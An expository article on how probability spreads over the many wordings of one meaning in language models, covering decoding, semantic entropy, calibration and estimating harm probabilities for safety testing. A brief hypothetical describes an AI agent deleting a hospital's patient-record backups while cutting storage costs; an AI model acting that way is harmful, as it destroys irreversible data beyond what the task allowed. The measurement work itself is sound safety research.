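# When many wordings share one meaning: the probability of harmful outputs in language models

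## The probability of a string and the probability of a meaning

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model takes in a user's message and computes how probable each continuation is, and the software builds a reply from those probabilities. How often a chatbot will help someone make a poison, for example, depends on the probability that its reply contains working instructions in any wording. This is easy to confuse with the probability of one exact set of instructions, word for word, which may be negligible. The probability across all wordings can be far larger because the same instructions can be worded in a vast number of ways.

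### From tokens to strings

A model builds its text out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of some tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

This is next-token prediction, and the rest follows from repeating it. A string is one complete output: an exact sequence of tokens $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ that finishes with a special end token. Its probability after a prompt $x$ is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

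$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, insists on a point that loose talk of "predicting the next word" hides. The model supplies a whole distribution over tokens, and picking one of them is a separate decision. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time:

$$y_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

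The output is then always the same. It need not be the most probable string, because a less probable first token can lead to a much more probable continuation, as *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, points out. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, $y_t \sim P(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, and whole strings then turn up with exactly their string probabilities. Temperature, $T$, is a setting that reshapes each next-token distribution before the draw:

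$$P_T(v) \propto P(v)^{1/T}$$

A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the distribution more even. It is harder to tell from the formula how temperature affects the probability of a meaning with many wordings.

Two more terms come from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for responses that score well on some measure. Reward alone can teach the model to exploit flaws in the measure. So developers keep a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before this stage, and charge the model in training (the policy, $\pi$) for departing from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective as the reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

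$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the new model than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty is large when the new model assigns substantial probability to outputs that the reference model considered unlikely. The sum runs over strings, which matters when many strings share a meaning.

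### Adding up the wordings

A meaning, for present purposes, is a set $M$ of strings that someone treats as equivalent: they give the same answer, say, or do the same harm. A single reply cannot be two strings at once, so the probabilities simply add:

$$P(M \mid x) = \sum_{y \in M} P(y \mid x)$$

The meaning probability is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in $M$, for a given prompt and a given way of sampling. When $M$ contains every harmful string, this sum is the harm probability. The number of strings in $M$ is the meaning's multiplicity. The mathematics is not new, and the same sum appears elsewhere under other names. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a paper on making models run faster, calls it "semantic probability". Someone still has to decide which strings belong in $M$, and methods such as semantic entropy use a second model to do this.

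A clinical example from Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, shows why the sum is worth taking. The phrases "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. Under one prompt a model might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and under a reworded prompt with the same information, 0.20 and 0.40. The likeliest phrase has changed. The probability that the model's answer is one of the two urgent phrases is 0.60 both times. (That is a fact about the model's wording, and Dixon keeps it apart from the probability that the patient really is an urgent case.)

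In a more lopsided case, a user asks a chatbot for help with something dangerous, and the model can only refuse or comply.

| | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strings | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability of each string | 0.0999 | 0.000000001 |
| Probability of the meaning | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Refusal leads by about a hundred million to one when we compare the most likely string of each kind, but trails by a hundred thousand to one in number of strings. In total probability it leads by 999 to one, and the total determines how often a user gets each kind of reply. Comparing the most likely strings gives the correct order here but overstates refusal's lead by a factor of a hundred thousand, which is the ratio of the two multiplicities.

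The overstatement has practical consequences. Suppose a million people send this request. About a thousand of them get a harmful reply, and hardly any two of those replies are identical. A safety team that picked one harmful string in advance and watched for it would have a one in a thousand chance of seeing it. A team that tested with greedy decoding would see no harmful replies. Any branch that can still end in a refusal has a probability of at least 0.0999, while all the harmful strings together have a probability of 0.001, so the most probable next token is always on a branch that can end in a refusal. Real models show a similar gap. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of a set of harmful queries under greedy decoding, and to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

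The most likely string may not even have the most likely meaning. For example, one meaning might have four strings with probability 0.1 each, while another has 600 strings with probability 0.001 each. The four most likely strings all have the first meaning, but a randomly sampled reply has the second meaning 60% of the time.

Counting strings is no safer as a shortcut. The softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every possible token sequence gets some probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes, and almost any meaning has an astronomical number of strings if one counts those that will never occur. How evenly the probability is spread over them matters more. An identity makes this exact. Let $H_M$ be the within-meaning entropy, that is, the entropy of the distribution over strings once we know that the output has meaning $M$. Then

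$$\log P(M \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x, M)}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big] + H_M$$

The first term is the typical log-probability of a single wording, and the second is the increase from having many wordings. In the example, the base-10 log-probability of harmful compliance is −9 + 6 = −3. If one of the million strings held nearly all of the 0.001 probability, the second term would be close to zero and the other 999,999 strings would add little to the total. The example assumes an even spread over the million strings to keep the arithmetic simple.

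### How researchers noticed the split

The difference between strings and meanings first caused trouble in multiple-choice tests. Around 2020, researchers commonly tested models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 by computing the string probability of each listed answer and treating the most probable one as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that this underrates a model whenever the right answer has popular synonyms. "Computer" and "PC" can name the same thing, and any probability given to one is unavailable to the other. One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a correct answer that is not on the list, leaving very little for "whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as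 the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" on the list.

Their correction divides out how rare a wording is to begin with:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral prompt, such as the word "because" for a question about causes. An odd phrase like "whirlpool bath" is improbable after the neutral prompt too, so its oddness largely cancels, and the score mainly measures how much the question raised the phrase's probability. This score is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). It takes little compute and works around not knowing the meaning probability, without adding up the probabilities of synonyms.

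The corrected score worked often enough to become popular. Across 16 test sets and every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA rose from 33.2% with raw string probability to 58.0%, and on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. Accuracy fell on some other sets, including ARC Easy, where the same model dropped from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this drop to stock answers that are likely phrases whatever the question.

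"Surface Form Competition" tested whether competition between wordings caused the errors by reversing the questions in COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. In the reversed format, the model scored one fixed sentence after each candidate answer, so there were no rival wordings to compare. In a question about why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" and a near-identical "3:30AM" version had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 in the original format, but both scored about −12 in the reversed one. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The overall scores are less convincing than the paper suggests, because raw string probability did better on the reversed test for only four of the eight model sizes, the same for one, and worse for three, including the largest. Competition between wordings was real, but it remained unclear how many of the wrong answers it explained.

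Part of the difficulty was that nobody had a way to measure it. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, supplied one. Write $G_\ell$ for the set of all strings that mean the same as a listed answer $\ell$. The amount of surface form competition is the probability that the synonyms take away, summed over the list $L$:

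$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

This cannot be computed directly, because nobody can list every member of $G_\ell$. But we can compute the probability of the listed answers, and the competition cannot exceed the probability that remains. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, competition cannot have changed the result. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could consist entirely of synonyms for "puddle" and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable.

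Wiegreffe and colleagues then reduced the leftover by showing models the list of answers in the prompt, along with a few solved examples. For models trained to follow instructions, two examples were enough to rule out any effect of competition on at least 95% of questions. Accuracy did not always rise as well. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the rank correlation between probability on the listed answers and accuracy was close to +1 for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 and for text-davinci-003, but −0.84 for two models that had learned only to predict text. In a further experiment, showing the list without the question raised the probability on listed answers from zero to 67% on average and shifted accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding the question raised that probability by only three more points but raised accuracy by about twelve. This suggests that models learn from the list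 which wordings are acceptable but need the question to tell which meaning is right. The PMI correction generally made the strongest models worse.

Those models are long obsolete, and testers have mostly found ways around the problem. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the formats now in use. In one, the model sees the options with letters attached and only has to produce a letter, so each answer has a single short string and synonyms no longer matter. That format becomes more competitive as models grow, while small models early in training give a clearer signal when they score the full answer text without seeing the alternatives. Qian and colleagues still test PMI, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) still takes precautions against surface form competition when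 it scores by probability. But lettering the answers requires someone to list the meanings beforehand, and no such list exists for a chatbot's free-form reply to a dangerous request.

### The likeliest string in open-ended text

The most probable string is even rarer in free-form text. Aboulalaâ supposes that the most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step. The most probable string of seven tokens then has probability $0.45^7$, about 0.0037, or one draw in 270. (Aboulalaâ prints 0.0023, which is the figure for a token probability of 0.42.) The most probable string of a hundred tokens has a probability of about $10^{-35}$, so sampling will practically never produce it.

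Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how widely machine translation models spread probability across different translations of a sentence. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence, and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On sentences held back from the training data, the samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for German and under 1% for the other two languages. For 87.3% of the Sinhala-to-English test sentences, no translation came up twice.

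Not all of that spread is paraphrase. Eikema and Aziz counted strings without sorting them by meaning, and a model trained on little Sinhala presumably gives mistranslations a good deal of probability. Still, their preferred remedy comes close to adding up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning. It samples 30 translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest, so a translation scores higher when the sample contains close paraphrases of it. (If similarity were 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the rule would return a string with the most common meaning in the sample, which is an estimate of the most probable meaning.) On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, this method scored 26.0 on a common quality measure, compared with 24.3 for the standard search for a high-probability string, but it scored lower than the standard search for German.

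The search for the single most likely string can also return an empty string. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey, recounts that this often happened when researchers ran the search exactly on translation models. The number of possible wordings offers at least a partial explanation. There is only one empty string, and if a good translation has thousands of wordings, each of them may be less probable than the empty string even when the model rarely produces it. Where Eikema and Aziz found an empty output at all, it appeared about once in a thousand samples. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found that the most likely string was sometimes empty in the much larger LLaMA models too, and more often for open-ended prompts, which one would expect to allow more wordings.

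String probability is not a dependable guide to quality in newer models either. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested eight ways of generating text on six benchmarks. Across different questions, answers with a higher string probability were often more likely to be correct. Among several answers to the same question, string probability was not consistently related to correctness, and switching to a method that produced more probable strings did not reliably improve accuracy. They did not test whether pooling answers by meaning predicts correctness better, so their results don't show that the probability of a meaning is a better guide.

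### Many token sequences for one text

The same visible text can correspond to several token sequences, but this kind of multiplicity can mostly be ignored. A vocabulary that contains "cab", "ca", "c", "ab", "a" and "b" can spell "cab" in four ways, which count as four strings with one meaning. The number of tokenizations grows quickly with the length of the text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, calculate that the abstract of their own paper has more than $10^{267}$ tokenizations under the vocabulary of the Llama 2 model.

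Yet nearly all of a string's probability usually falls on its canonical tokenization, the one that the model's software produces by default and that was used in training. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the remainder falls on close variants, such as the canonical tokenization with one token split in two. In terms of the identity above, the multiplicity is enormous but the within-meaning entropy is tiny. Some rare words are exceptions. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found 99.48% of the probability on a non-canonical tokenization and 0.04% on the canonical one.

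Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated how much probability one misses by scoring only the default tokenization of a text. Summing over tokenizations usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, and by 1% to 2% for material such as tweets and transcribed speeches. These are percentages of a logarithm, so a small improvement can correspond to a large ratio of probabilities. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.005 bits per character, which makes a 100-character text about 1.4 times as probable as its default tokenization. At the same rate, a 3,000-character text would be about 30,000 times as probable, though the probability of any particular text of that length is very small to begin with.

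Estimating harm by sampling replies and reading them avoids the problem of multiple tokenizations, because every tokenization of a harmful text reads the same. An exact calculation has to sum over the tokenizations, and Geh and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for even one text, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist. A huge number of texts can express one harmful meaning, so in practice its probability has to be estimated.

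## Deciding which outputs mean the same

The probability of a meaning depends on which strings we count as sharing it. Suppose users ask a chatbot when a television service launched, and it answers "1998" half the time and "1 October 1998" the other half. A user who wants only the year can correctly treat these as one answer with probability 1, while a user who wants the day can correctly treat them as two answers with probability 0.5 each.

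Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make this decision an explicit part of the mathematics. Their collapsing function $B$ takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns one of $K$ classes. The probability of class $k$ is then

$$P_B(k \mid x) = \Pr_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[B(x,y) = k\big] = \sum_{y \,:\, B(x,y) = k} P(y \mid x)$$

This is the meaning probability again, with $M$ as the set of strings that $B$ puts in class $k$. Every string goes into exactly one class, so the class probabilities add up to one. $B$ takes the prompt as an input because the meaning of "yes" depends on the question. Otherwise $B$ can be any rule, even one that sorts outputs by their first letter. In their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues mostly used pattern matching to pick out the final answer to a maths problem. For other questions, a second language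 model reduced each answer to a short standard form and grouped the results.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known way of grouping outputs comes from research on when to trust a model's answers. A model that reliably names the capital of France may still spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and longer versions, so measuring uncertainty over strings makes it look unsure. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead, using a quantity called semantic entropy. Entropy is the average of $-\log P$ over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads out.

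The calculation starts with sampling. Say that ten answers to the question about France come out as five "Paris", four "It's Paris" and one "London", which is a version of an example that Kuhn and colleagues use. Next comes clustering. A small model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another compares the answers in pairs. It sees the question along with each answer, because a bare "Paris" asserts nothing. Two answers go into the same cluster if each follows from the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass in both directions, and "London" stays alone. Adding up the shares gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the last step is to take the entropy of those two numbers:

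$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

The entropy over the three strings, with shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, is 0.943. The difference of 0.618 is uncertainty about wording alone. The two parts always add up in this way:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(B \mid x) + \sum_k P_B(k \mid x)\, H_k$$

The left side is the total entropy over strings. The right side is the entropy over meanings plus the average within-meaning entropy, with each meaning weighted by its probability. This follows from multiplying the earlier identity for $\log P(M \mid x)$ by $P(M \mid x)$ and summing over all meanings. In the example, the Paris cluster splits five to four between two wordings, so its within-meaning entropy is 0.687, or 0.618 after weighting by 0.9. "London" has a single wording, so it adds nothing to the average. If the four "It's Paris" answers had been "Rome" instead, the total would still be 0.943, but all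 of it would be uncertainty about meaning.

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether high semantic entropy goes with wrong answers. They drew ten answers per question from OPT, an open family of models with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 reading questions from CoQA. They scored each uncertainty measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more measured uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the clusters scored 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA the model gave an average of 3.89 different meanings when it got a question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Against 300 hand-labelled answers, the clustering was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA.

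Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) later ran a larger test, published in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It covered 30 combinations of six newer models and five question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. They aimed to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, even if that answer is dangerous. It therefore cannot replace a harm probability, although the clustering step can help to estimate one.

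The *Nature* paper also weights the clusters differently. The formula printed in 2023 averages $-\log P$ over the clusters with equal weight, which would give 1.20 in the Paris example. Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. They rescale because they replace each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't count for less. On that measure, four two-token answers with a probability of 0.25 each would add up to 2. A simpler "discrete" version uses each cluster's share of the samples and performs about as well. Only the discrete version estimates a meaning probability in the sense used here, and it does so for their sampling method, which cut off the least probable tokens at every step and so could exclude some rare meanings entirely.

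Ten samples are also very few. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared entropies from ten samples with entropies from a hundred and found that ten usually give too low a figure, because some meanings have not turned up yet. They adapted a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen exactly once. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ clusters, and $f_1$ of those clusters have a single member, the estimated number of meanings is

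$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

For the ten answers about France, this gives an estimate of about 2.2. A correction based partly on this estimate brought the ten-sample entropies closer to the hundred-sample ones in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The correction can do little for a meaning with a probability of 0.001. Ten samples will miss such a meaning 99% of the time, but the meaning contributes only about 0.007 to the true entropy.

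### Where sameness breaks down

Clustering outputs by meaning only makes sense if, whenever A means the same as B and B means the same as C, A also means the same as C. Strict logical equivalence has this property, but practical tests may lack it. Farquhar and colleagues loosened their test when they moved from short answers to biographies, counting two statements as the same if at least one followed from the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", even though those two dates contradict each other.

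The order of the samples can then change the result, because the usual procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster, typically the first. If "1998" comes first, all three answers land in one cluster, but if it comes last, they form two. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, raises the same worry about the original 2023 method.

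Researchers have tried several fixes. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) puts all answers linked by a chain of matches into one cluster. Order then no longer matters, but a single vague answer such as "1998" can put two contradictory dates in the same cluster. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the variety of claims in model outputs, adds a claim to a cluster after one match and then splits the larger clusters. Liu assumes that the judging model labels a pair "same" with one probability if the two answers share a meaning and with another if they don't. Liu then infers the clusters from all the labels together, using a standard method for finding communities in networks, and proves that the resulting entropy approaches the true value as the number of answers grows. The proof covers errors that vary at random from pair to pair. If the judging model always separates a year from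 a full date, more samples will not correct the error. This happened to Farquhar and colleagues, whose method reported a confabulation because some answers gave the year of a launch and others gave the day.

Answers that share nearly every word can still contradict each other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested the usual tools for comparing answers on 1,000 pairs for each kind of difficulty. Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects lie close together, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". Models trained to judge entailment made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris"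 and a longer sentence saying the same thing.

Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison should test for factual equivalence, meaning whether two answers state the same fact in reply to the question. They trained a comparison model to do this, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B that another model had marked right or wrong. They treated two right answers to a question as having the same meaning, and a right answer and a wrong one as having different meanings. Replacing the usual comparison with the trained model improved the uncertainty scores in 120 of 126 tests and raised the average AUROC for semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. The starting figure is far below the 0.790 reported in *Nature*, but that study used different models and questions, and it judged entailment between short answers with the much larger GPT-3.5.

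This is good evidence that the choice of collapsing function matters. It is weaker evidence that factual equivalence suits every purpose, because the training method assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. One of McCabe and colleagues' test questions asks for a piece of music by Beethoven, and hundreds of different pieces would be right answers. A request for a way to defraud someone also has many different workable answers.

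More elaborate clustering does not always help. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced near-exact matching of short answers with entailment clustering on two question sets, and AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement between answers. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. McCabe and colleagues found that entailment clustering agreed with a human annotator on 80% to 89% of pairs. Wrong merges can make a model look too certain, and wrong splits too uncertain (*Embedding Semantic Entropy*, 2026). A wrong merge also makes the estimated probability of a single meaning too high, because it includes outputs with another meaning, and a wrong split makes it too low.

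A yes-or-no verdict also discards information when two meanings are close but not identical. Semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house", as Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, observe. Their alternative puts graded similarities between answers into a matrix, scales it so that the diagonal adds up to one, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity $s$, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

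$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1+s}{2},\ \frac{1-s}{2}$$

When $s = 0$, the entropy is 0.693, the same as for two unrelated and equally likely meanings. It falls to 0.325 at $s = 0.8$ and to zero at $s = 1$. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure can reproduce semantic entropy for any clustering. Their measure generally predicted errors better across 60 combinations of models and question sets. For the largest Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

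Graded similarity helps measure uncertainty, but it does not by itself give the probability of a meaning. To calculate that, someone must first pick a similarity cut-off to decide which strings count, then add up their probabilities. One could instead give each output a harm score between 0 and 1 and take the average. But an average of 0.001 might mean that one reply in a thousand is catastrophic, or that every reply is very slightly bad.

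### What counts as the same harm

Estimating harm probability avoids some of these difficulties. The collapsing function needs only two classes, harmful and not harmful, and a judge can label each output separately. Without pairwise comparisons, the judge can't find that A means the same as B and B the same as C, but A differs from C. Someone still has to define what counts as harmful.

The table gives invented probabilities for two cases under three definitions of "the same harm". In the first, a user asks a chatbot for help getting hold of an elderly relative's savings, and the developer already knows of one harmful reply, a phone script for impersonating a bank employee. In the second, many hospitals ask an AI agent to cut their storage costs, and the developer has once seen the agent delete a hospital's backups of patient records.

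| What counts as the same | Savings request | Storage task |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, up to paraphrase | The known phone script: 0.0001 | The known series of commands: 0.0002 |
| Same plan | Posing as someone she trusts: 0.0008 | Deleting the backups by any commands: 0.0010 |
| Same consequence | She loses her savings: 0.0030 | The hospital cannot recover its records: 0.0006 |

In the savings case, the probability rises thirtyfold from the first definition to the last, because many plans lead to the same loss and each plan can be worded in many ways. In the storage case, the probability rises and then falls. It falls because half of the hospitals have a second copy of their records, which lowers the probability by 0.0005, while other routes to the same loss, such as a setting that lets backups expire, add only 0.0001.

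A filter for one known text needs only the first definition. Someone who wants to know what a model tends to propose will care about the plan, and the people at risk will care about the consequence. Consequences are the hardest to judge from the text because they depend on facts outside it, such as whether a second copy exists. The same string can be disastrous in one hospital and harmless in another. A collapsing function that takes only the prompt and the output as input cannot distinguish these cases, so anyone judging consequences has to know the circumstances or estimate how often the output would do damage. Two teams could therefore test the same model in the same way and report harm probabilities that differ by a factor of thirty without either making a mistake.

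Even under an agreed definition the judge will make mistakes, and when harm is rare these can outnumber the real cases. Let $p$ be the true harm probability, $s$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

In the earlier example, a million requests lead to a thousand harmful replies. A judge that catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 950 harmful replies and 9,990 harmless ones. The apparent harm probability is then about 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and 91% of the flagged replies are harmless. If the true probability were one in a million, the apparent one would be 1.0001%, which in practice nobody could distinguish from the 1% expected with no harmful replies.

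Solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction, $p = (r - f)/(s - f)$, but it only works if $f$ is known very precisely. In the example, a tester who estimated $f$ at 0.9% instead of 1% would get a harm probability of 0.0021, about double the true value, and one who estimated it at 1.1% would get a negative number. Having people read the flagged replies is usually better, since only 10,940 of the million are flagged. This removes the false alarms but still leaves out the 50 harmful replies that the judge missed. The error rates above for clustering come from factual questions, and a judge of harm may do better or worse, but an error rate of several percent would be far too high for measuring an event with a probability of 0.001.

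### Whether a sampled share is a belief

A model's confidence on a question is the probability of the most likely meaning among its answers. If 70 of 100 sampled answers name Paris, its confidence is about 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if, among all the questions on which its confidence is 70%, the most likely meaning is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Testing for calibration checks only part of the claim that the model considers Paris 70% likely to be right.

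Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, usually pass this test. Training never asks for it directly, and the explanation they propose turns on the training loss, which is the average of $-\log P$ over the training text. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. If it lowered the probability of every string with its favourite meaning by one common factor and raised all the others to match, its confidence would drop to 60%. The relative probabilities of the wordings within that meaning would stay the same, and the average loss would fall by

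$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds every such improvement that is easy to learn. It also requires that the model can predict, before producing the first token, how its probability will divide among the possible meanings, because the adjustment to that token depends on this division.

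Two studies provide some independent support for that requirement. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations and could predict whether its semantic entropy would be high or low, even before it generated anything. This prediction contains much less information than a full distribution over meanings, but it is consistent with the requirement. Nakkiran and colleagues ran a more direct test on base models from the Qwen2.5 family. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict the distribution of its own final answers from the question alone, and the models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated.

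Their main test consisted of more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied with a word or a sentence, and models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. Models tuned to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, and typically too confident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the miscalibration comes mainly from training the model to favour responses that raters had preferred. Calibration stayed fairly good after the earlier stage of training on example responses, which uses the same loss as text prediction, but became much worse after the preference training.

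Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, also worsened calibration on maths, even in base models, which became underconfident. On the easier problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. The explanation fits this case, since a model that still has to work out its answer can't predict it before the first token.

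So for a base model that answers a factual question directly, the share of samples with the leading meaning is a fair guide to the chance that this answer is right. Chatbots have usually gone through preference training or reinforcement learning, and many reason before they reply, so for them the share mostly describes behaviour. A chatbot that refuses a request in 999 of 1,000 samples need not be 99.9% confident, in any sense, that refusing is right. These experiments also don't show that small probabilities are calibrated, even in base models, because they tested only the leading meaning, and 50 samples would miss a meaning with a probability of 0.001 about 95% of the time. The frequency still matters for users' safety, whether or not it reflects the model's confidence.

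## How temperature treats meanings with many wordings

Changing the temperature changes a meaning's probability by an amount that depends on how widely that probability is spread over the meaning's wordings. The mathematics is simplest for whole-sequence temperature, which acts on complete strings. Everyday chatbots apply temperature to one token at a time, which often has a similar but weaker effect.

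### Rescaling complete strings

Whole-sequence temperature raises the probability of each string to the power $a = 1/T$ and divides by a single total, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

$$P_T(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^a}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^a}$$

To find what happens to a meaning $M$, we add up the top line over its strings. Each string's probability is the probability of the meaning times the string's share of it, $P(y \mid x) = P(M \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, M)$, so

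$$\sum_{y \in M} P(y \mid x)^a = P(M \mid x)^a \sum_{y \in M} P(y \mid x, M)^a = P(M \mid x)^a \, e^{(1-a)H_a(M)}$$

where

$$H_a(M) = \frac{1}{1-a} \log \sum_{y \in M} P(y \mid x, M)^a$$

This is the meaning's new weight. Dividing it by the total weight of all meanings gives the new probability.

The quantity $H_a$ is the Rényi entropy of order $a$. Like ordinary entropy, it measures how widely a distribution spreads, and $e^{H_a}$ is an effective number of wordings. For $N$ equally likely wordings, the effective number is $N$ at every order. When some wordings are more likely than others, the rare ones count more at lower orders, which correspond to higher temperatures. Rare wordings can therefore dominate at a high temperature even if they hardly matter at a low one. Suppose one wording has 99% of a meaning's probability and a million rare wordings share the other 1% equally. The effective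 number of wordings is 1.02 at order 2 ($T = 0.5$) and about 10,200 at order ½ ($T = 2$). As the order approaches 1, $H_a$ approaches the ordinary within-meaning entropy, which gives an effective number of 1.2 in this example.

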